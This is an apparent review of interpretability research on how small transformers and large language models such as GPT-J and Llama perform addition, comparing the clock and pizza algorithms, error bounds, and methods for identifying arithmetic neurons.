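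$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention by deleting everything else from the embeddings. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. The comparison matters more than either figure alone, because the clock formula would explain about 80% even if the network followed the pizza formula exactly. Someone who tried only the clock formula might well have accepted it.

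Two other measures also separated the networks:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The 99% score is weak evidence about the algorithm, because a network that adds the two embeddings with equal weights will almost certainly respond equally to both. The 33% score is more informative because it shows that the other network does more than average its inputs.

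Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that most of the variation depends on $a-b$, as the pizza formula predicts.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks' scores switched sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. But these comparisons cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained.

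### Neurons as points in an integral

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the neurons double the angle by running every input. This shows that the doubling happens but doesn't explain how ReLU produces it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2024) gives an explanation for transformers with constant attention, again with $p = 59$.

In their main network, one frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activations of most neurons. They also found that the phase of a neuron's output weights is twice the phase $\phi$ of its input. Apart from a constant, such a neuron adds this to the logit of $c$:

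$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)$$

The factor in $a-b$ is the same for all neurons of this frequency, so we can take its size outside and deal with the rest. If the phases are spread around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

$$I=\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi$$

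Write $\theta$ for $\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi$ and $D$ for $w(a+b-c)$. Then $wc+2\phi$ equals $2\theta-D$. ReLU sets the integrand to zero except where $\theta$ is between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so

$$I=\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\cos(2\theta-D)\,d\theta$$

Expanding the second cosine gives $\cos2\theta\cos D+\sin2\theta\sin D$. The sine part cancels, because it takes opposite values at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. What remains is

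$$I=\cos D\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the wave that peaks at the right answer. If the factor in $a-b$ is negative, ReLU passes the other half of the circle, but the result is the same because a half turn in $\phi$ is a full turn in $2\phi$. With the factor restored, the group's output matches the pizza formula.

A network has only a limited number of neurons, so it computes a sum of rectangles under the curve. Each neuron's phase says where to measure the curve, and its weights set the rectangle's width. Here is how quickly evenly spaced neurons approach the integral when $a+b=c=0$:

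| Neurons | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.785 | 18% |
| 16 | 0.693 | 4% |
| 32 | 0.673 | 1% |
| Integral | 0.667 | – |

In the trained network, neighbouring phases of the frequency 12 neurons are 0.054 radians apart on average, which corresponds to about 116 neurons around the circle, but the gaps are quite uneven. Over all inputs, the total for each of the four key frequencies differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of its typical size.

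### A bound without running every input

Measuring those errors still requires running every input. Yip and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an explanation should let you put an upper limit on the error using the weights alone.

Their argument relies on the curve under the integral never being steeper than 2. At a distance $x$ from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most $2x$. Adding up these differences gives a maximum error that depends only on the phases and widths, not on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so a single calculation covers every question and every answer.

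For $n$ evenly spaced neurons, the limit on the error is $2\pi^2/n$. With 32 neurons this is 0.62, just below the integral's highest value of 0.67, although the real error in the table is only 0.006. The limit is much larger than the real error because its derivation uses the steepest slope everywhere and ignores errors that cancel.

For the trained network, the error bounds were 48% to 70% of the output's typical size, including an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. Anything below 100% is informative, because simply assuming that the neurons output zero would give an error of 100%. But an error half the size of the output could easily change which answer has the highest logit, so these bounds don't prove that the network adds correctly.

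A compact bound shows that the explanation captures how the layer works, whereas a table of the layer's outputs on every input could be perfectly accurate without explaining anything. The bound also saves computation, but that matters little with $p$ = 59, because it is easy to run all 3,481 pairs.

Yip and colleagues then checked 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same dominant frequency. Those 100 networks contained 358 frequency groups, and in 82% of the groups the measured errors were below 0.1, compared with a typical output size of 0.85. The integral therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all. Yip and colleagues also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work and would need to be automated to be practical elsewhere.

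### The small wave that changes the logits

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their network's complete logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. This seems to contradict the pizza account, since the network had constant attention.

The explanation lies in the few per cent of the pre-activations that the dominant frequency leaves out. In about 84% of the neurons across the 151 networks, the second-largest wave has twice the main frequency. Its phase is usually twice the main phase plus half a turn. To see what this wave does, split ReLU into two halves:

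$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12x$$

The half with the absolute value produces the pizza logits. On its own, it fits the pizza formula with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The other half passes the pre-activation straight through. The main wave cancels there when the phases are even, but the wave of twice the frequency has the right phase to survive. Over the whole group, it adds a multiple of

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

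This term supports the right answer most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, which is exactly where the pizza fails. The table shows the calculated height of the peak at the right answer, with and without a correction one third as large as the main term:

| Angle between a and b | Pizza alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
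| 120° | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 150° | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The corrected peak is nearly level up to 120°. The clock formula would explain 98% of the variance in these corrected logits and the pizza formula 89%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same waves in 2023 and called them "accompanying pizzas". They worked out the same formula but concluded that the waves played no significant role in the final predictions, partly because the waves alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Isolating a single circle removes the waves, which helps explain why the pizza formula fitted so well in that experiment.

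Fitting neurons one frequency at a time can miss part of how a network works. If you replaced every pre-activation in such a network with its dominant wave, each fit might explain 96% of the variance and the network might still answer nearly every question correctly, but you would have removed the part that makes its logits resemble a clock's.

### One mechanism or two?

McCracken and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. To support this, they examined neurons from a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released. After McCracken and colleagues reordered the inputs, these neurons looked almost identical to simple neurons (a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$).

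Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then studied all the neurons of one frequency together. If a simple neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both inputs, its pre-activation is

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Every neuron in the group therefore receives a combination of the same two numbers, which are the ones the pizza algorithm uses. If the two phases are unrelated, the group needs four numbers: the sine and cosine of each input. The clock algorithm would need $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which can't appear in a simple neuron's value before ReLU.

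They tested this on one pizza network and one clock network, both released by Zhong and colleagues. In each, two combinations of the pre-activations accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined. The plotted points from both networks filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas a clock's points would lie on the edge of a circle. This shape is better evidence against a clock than the variance figure, because a clock would also need only two combinations.

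They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, after the inputs were reordered, these were mostly pairs with $a$ close to $b$, which suggests that the two phases match. In networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, the most activating inputs were spread widely and the neurons needed four numbers, so the method can detect differences between designs. The distributions for ordinary and constant attention differed only slightly, but the difference was statistically significant.

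In the abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues explicitly contrast their first-layer fits, which use separate waves, with the earlier fits by Nanda and colleagues, which include products of waves. The two results are more compatible than this contrast suggests. Nanda and colleagues fitted activations, which contain products even for simple neurons, so their good fits don't show that the products existed before ReLU.

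Other evidence for the clock is harder to dismiss, such as the two attention heads that computed products directly in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their networks with much weaker weight decay, so their results may not apply to that transformer. The 33% gradient symmetry also needs explaining, because a network that only averaged its inputs should score close to 100%.

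The evidence from logits is weaker than it looked in 2023. Yip and colleagues showed that a network that starts from midpoints can produce clock-like logits if a second wave corrects them. Distance irrelevance doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out how much the correct answer's logit varies overall. A network in which that logit hardly varied would still count as a pizza if the small variation came from $a-b$.

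A more direct test would target the step where the two accounts differ. One could replace a trained clock network's attention weights with their averages over all inputs and leave everything else unchanged. If the network still adds correctly, it doesn't need attention to multiply $a$ and $b$. If it fails, the attention pattern carries information that the midpoint account leaves out, even if that account fits the neurons almost perfectly.

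## Whether the same criteria find arithmetic neurons in large language models

The networks described so far were trained only on arithmetic. A large language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, and its neurons are also used for other tasks. Researchers can still run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through such a model, but they can't test every way of wording each question. They also have many more neurons to search, about 459,000 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

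### Ranking neurons without ablating each one

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J adds two-digit numbers. Patching every neuron was too expensive, so they used attribution patching, which estimates from the gradient how much an output measure $m$ would change if a neuron's activation went from $h$ to $h'$, its value on another sum:

$$\text{effect}\approx(h'-h)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

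If the activation would rise from 0.2 to 0.7, and the right answer's logit rises by 3 per unit of activation, the estimated change in the logit is 1.5. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. The estimate assumes that the logit changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong when later layers respond nonlinearly. An advantage over zero ablation is that a neuron whose activation barely changes scores close to zero, however large its average activation.

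Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the top 4,587 neurons, or 1%, and mean-ablated the rest. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. (Their patching experiments use only prompts that the intact model gets right, so this is presumably 80% of those.)

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) patched individual neurons in Llama3-8B and also found that a small set was enough for arithmetic. In the middle and late layers, it took only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%. The sets for two different operations, such as addition and division, overlapped by only 54% on average, so "arithmetic" is too broad to treat as a single output to explain.

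In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) selected 320 neurons as important for addition in the same model. Zeroing them reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. The drop therefore depends on which neurons are zeroed, not just how many. Zeroing may still overstate the selected neurons' importance if their average activations are large.

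### When the right logit rises and accuracy falls

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that mean-ablating some neurons raised the right answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. They suggested that the ablation helps some prompts a lot and others not at all, but did not investigate further.

For example, suppose the right answer's logit leads the best wrong one by 1 on each of four sums. An ablation raises the right logit by 8 on one sum and lowers it by 1.5 on the other three. The average right logit rises by almost 0.9, but accuracy falls from 100% to 25%.

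The measure also leaves out the logits of wrong answers. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, that number is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. An ablation that raised the right answer's logit by 2 and the logit of the answer 10 below it by 4 would count as an improvement, even if it caused an error. Measuring the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's logit would solve this second problem. Averages would still hide the first, so it is better to report accuracy too.

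### Lines and waves in a deeper network

When Kantamneni and Tegmark applied the Fourier transform to the top neurons' pre-activations as a function of $a+b$, the most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then fitted each pre-activation with lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$:

$$n(a,b)\approx\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\right]$$

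The separate terms show where the network adds $a$ and $b$. In the important layers from 14 to 18, the fits rely mostly on $a$ and $b$. From layer 19 onwards, they rely mostly on $a+b$, which the earlier layers have computed.

Replacing the real pre-activations with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance, with all other neurons mean-ablated in both cases. This is much weaker than Anders's result for the subtraction network, where using the fits barely reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that the formula has no wave in $a-b$, although multiplying a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$ always produces one.

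Neurons with larger effects tended to fit better. This supports using shape as a guide to importance, but the comparison covers only the top 1% and pools different layers. The work on selectivity showed that a trend in pooled layers may not hold within each layer.

### The write score and 28 neurons

A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B computes two weighted sums of its input, called the gate and the up value. It applies a smooth function similar to ReLU to the gate, then multiplies the result by the up value. Because such a neuron has no single pre-activation, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues selected neurons by their output weights in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026.

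They first looked for the part of the model's internal state that holds the answer. Each layer passes on a list of 4,096 numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained a search to find a few directions in this space along which copying values from one prompt to another changes the answer as predicted. For addition they used 16 directions after layer 18. If these directions form the columns of a matrix $R$, and $d$ is the list of output weights through which a neuron adds to the 4,096 numbers, the write score is

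$$\omega=\frac{\lVert R^{\top}d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the neuron writes only to the answer directions, and 0 means it doesn't write to them at all. For example, if $d$ has length 5 and its component along the answer directions has length 3, the score is 0.6.

Feucht and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons in layer 18 passed. A random list of weights would typically score $\sqrt{16/4096}$, or about 0.06, so chance can't explain these 28. But neurons between 0.06 and 0.4 may matter too. The score also ignores how active a neuron is, so a neuron that never does anything could pass. Ablation has to rule this out:

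| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Hours, up to 24 later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Months, up to 12 later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |

The 28 neurons are about 0.2% of the layer, and they account for most of its contribution to these tasks. But the keep-only test zeroed neurons only in layer 18, so the 86% isn't comparable with the 80% for GPT-J, where the ablation covered every layer. Most of the additional errors were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

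Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than zeroing them, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to the neurons' oscillation between positive and negative values. Reversing a wave shifts it by half a period, so a neuron of period 10 that supported sums ending in 7 would now support sums ending in 2. But reversal also changes each activation twice as much as zeroing does, so one would expect it to do more damage even if the neurons did not oscillate. Two neurons of period 2, which distinguish odd from even, provide clearer evidence. Zeroing just those two on questions about months shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

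The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In every group, the neurons' activations and output weights have the same period, as in the small networks. Feucht and colleagues detected the longest period in the layer's output using sums of up to 398. A wave of period 100 completes almost four cycles over that range, and a straight line could explain only about 4% of its variance, so the pattern they detected isn't just a linear trend.

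### The same neurons for months, weekdays and hours

The model uses these neurons even when the question isn't written as addition. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100.

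All but one of the neurons that passed the threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28 found for addition, and the exception was a neuron for hours. Calling them "addition neurons" is therefore reasonable, although they may have other uses in ordinary text.

The results did not carry over equally well to new wordings, so a set of neurons that is sufficient for one wording may not be for another. On a question about the time of a flight, the intact model was right 39% of the time. When only the 28 neurons were kept in layer 18, accuracy fell to 20%, slightly below the 23% with those neurons zeroed.

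Feucht and colleagues also steered the model towards chosen answers by changing its waves directly, but they had to make the waves about ten times as large as normal. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, acknowledges in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that this leaves the account incomplete.

### Sorting neurons by rules

Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to problems that fit a simple rule, and many such neurons together raise the right answer's logit. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for instance, is most active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Other rules concern remainders, digit patterns or equal operands.

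To test whether a neuron follows a rule, the paper counts the prompts that satisfy the rule, say $k$ of them, and takes the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, it first multiplies the activation by the neuron's output to the right answer. If the two sets share at least 60% of their prompts, the neuron is labelled with that rule. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

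A fixed overlap threshold is much easier to pass for common rules than for rare ones. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 50%, and a slight preference for even first numbers would raise the overlap past 60%. For a rule that one prompt in ten satisfies, the overlap expected by chance is only 10%.

The labels do have some predictive value. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that satisfied the rule, and by less on other prompts.

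Du and colleagues used only rules about the digits of the result, and only 66 of their 320 neurons met the same 60% criterion. This shorter list of rules may explain much of the difference from 91%. They instead trained a linear classifier to predict each digit from the activations, and ranked neurons by the size of their weights in it. Like the slope rule, this ranking depends on a neuron's scale. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its neuron's activation would correct this.

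Their main test was more demanding than ablation because it required a specific wrong answer. To change a final 6 into a 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average values on sums ending in 7. Over all pairs of digits, this worked 81% of the time for the units and 68% for the tens, but only 39% for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons. The success rate for the units was lower in two other Llama models, at 49% in a smaller one and 42% in a larger one.

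### Waves and rules can describe the same neuron

Suppose a neuron's activation is $\cos(2\pi(s-7)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum. It is 1 when the sum ends in 7 and 0.81 when it ends in 6 or 8. If all final digits are equally common, the tenth of prompts that activate the neuron most are exactly those whose sums end in 7. The neuron would therefore get a perfect score for the rule "the result ends in 7", even though its activation is a perfect wave and the rule leaves out its strong response to sums ending in 6 or 8.

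Du and colleagues' results suggest that this response matters. They noticed that changing a digit to a distant one often failed, and tentatively linked this to the circular representation of numbers. Their table supports the link. On average, the change worked 96% of the time between neighbouring digits, counting 9 and 0 as neighbours, and 62% of the time between digits five apart. Changing between 9 and 0 worked 93% of the time in one direction and 99% in the other, although they should have been the hardest pair if the digits lay on a line.

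Simple neurons can also carry out an exact algorithm together, as they do by majority voting in the network for addition modulo 23. So the two accounts are largely compatible as descriptions of single neurons.

The two studies differ on how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules and regard the wave account as only a partial view. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J uses the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the waves for $a$ and $b$, and their evidence was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. The studies also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations, and some of their rules, such as one in which a neuron promotes several unrelated division results, can't obviously be described in terms of waves.

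Both studies included GPT-J, so a direct comparison is possible. One could replace the activations of the same neurons with a fitted wave in one run and with a rule that allows only two values in another, and see which replacement preserves more of the model's answers.

### Which criteria survived

Removal and keep-only tests work in large language models, as long as the researcher specifies the wording of the prompts as well as the output. Random controls are still necessary. Matching a neuron's input period to its output period is also still useful, although Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons' effects on the logits were often too complex to describe with a simple wave.

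Periodicity alone is weaker evidence of an arithmetic neuron in a large language model than in a small network. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models all represent numbers with periodic components, but that only some training conditions produce representations from which a linear classifier can separate the numbers. A representation may therefore contain a periodic component that later layers cannot easily use.

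The neuron-logit map needed the biggest change. In a one-layer network it captures nearly all of a neuron's effect on the answer, but in GPT-J many neurons act mainly through later layers. About 700 of the 4,587 top neurons accounted for 80% of the group's direct effect on the logits. Ranking by direct effect alone would miss many of the neurons that compute the sum, so researchers use patching or write scores instead.

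Researchers also have to check what else the selected neurons do. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, ablating arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. This supports calling them specialised, but a neuron that is essential for addition can still contribute to untested tasks.
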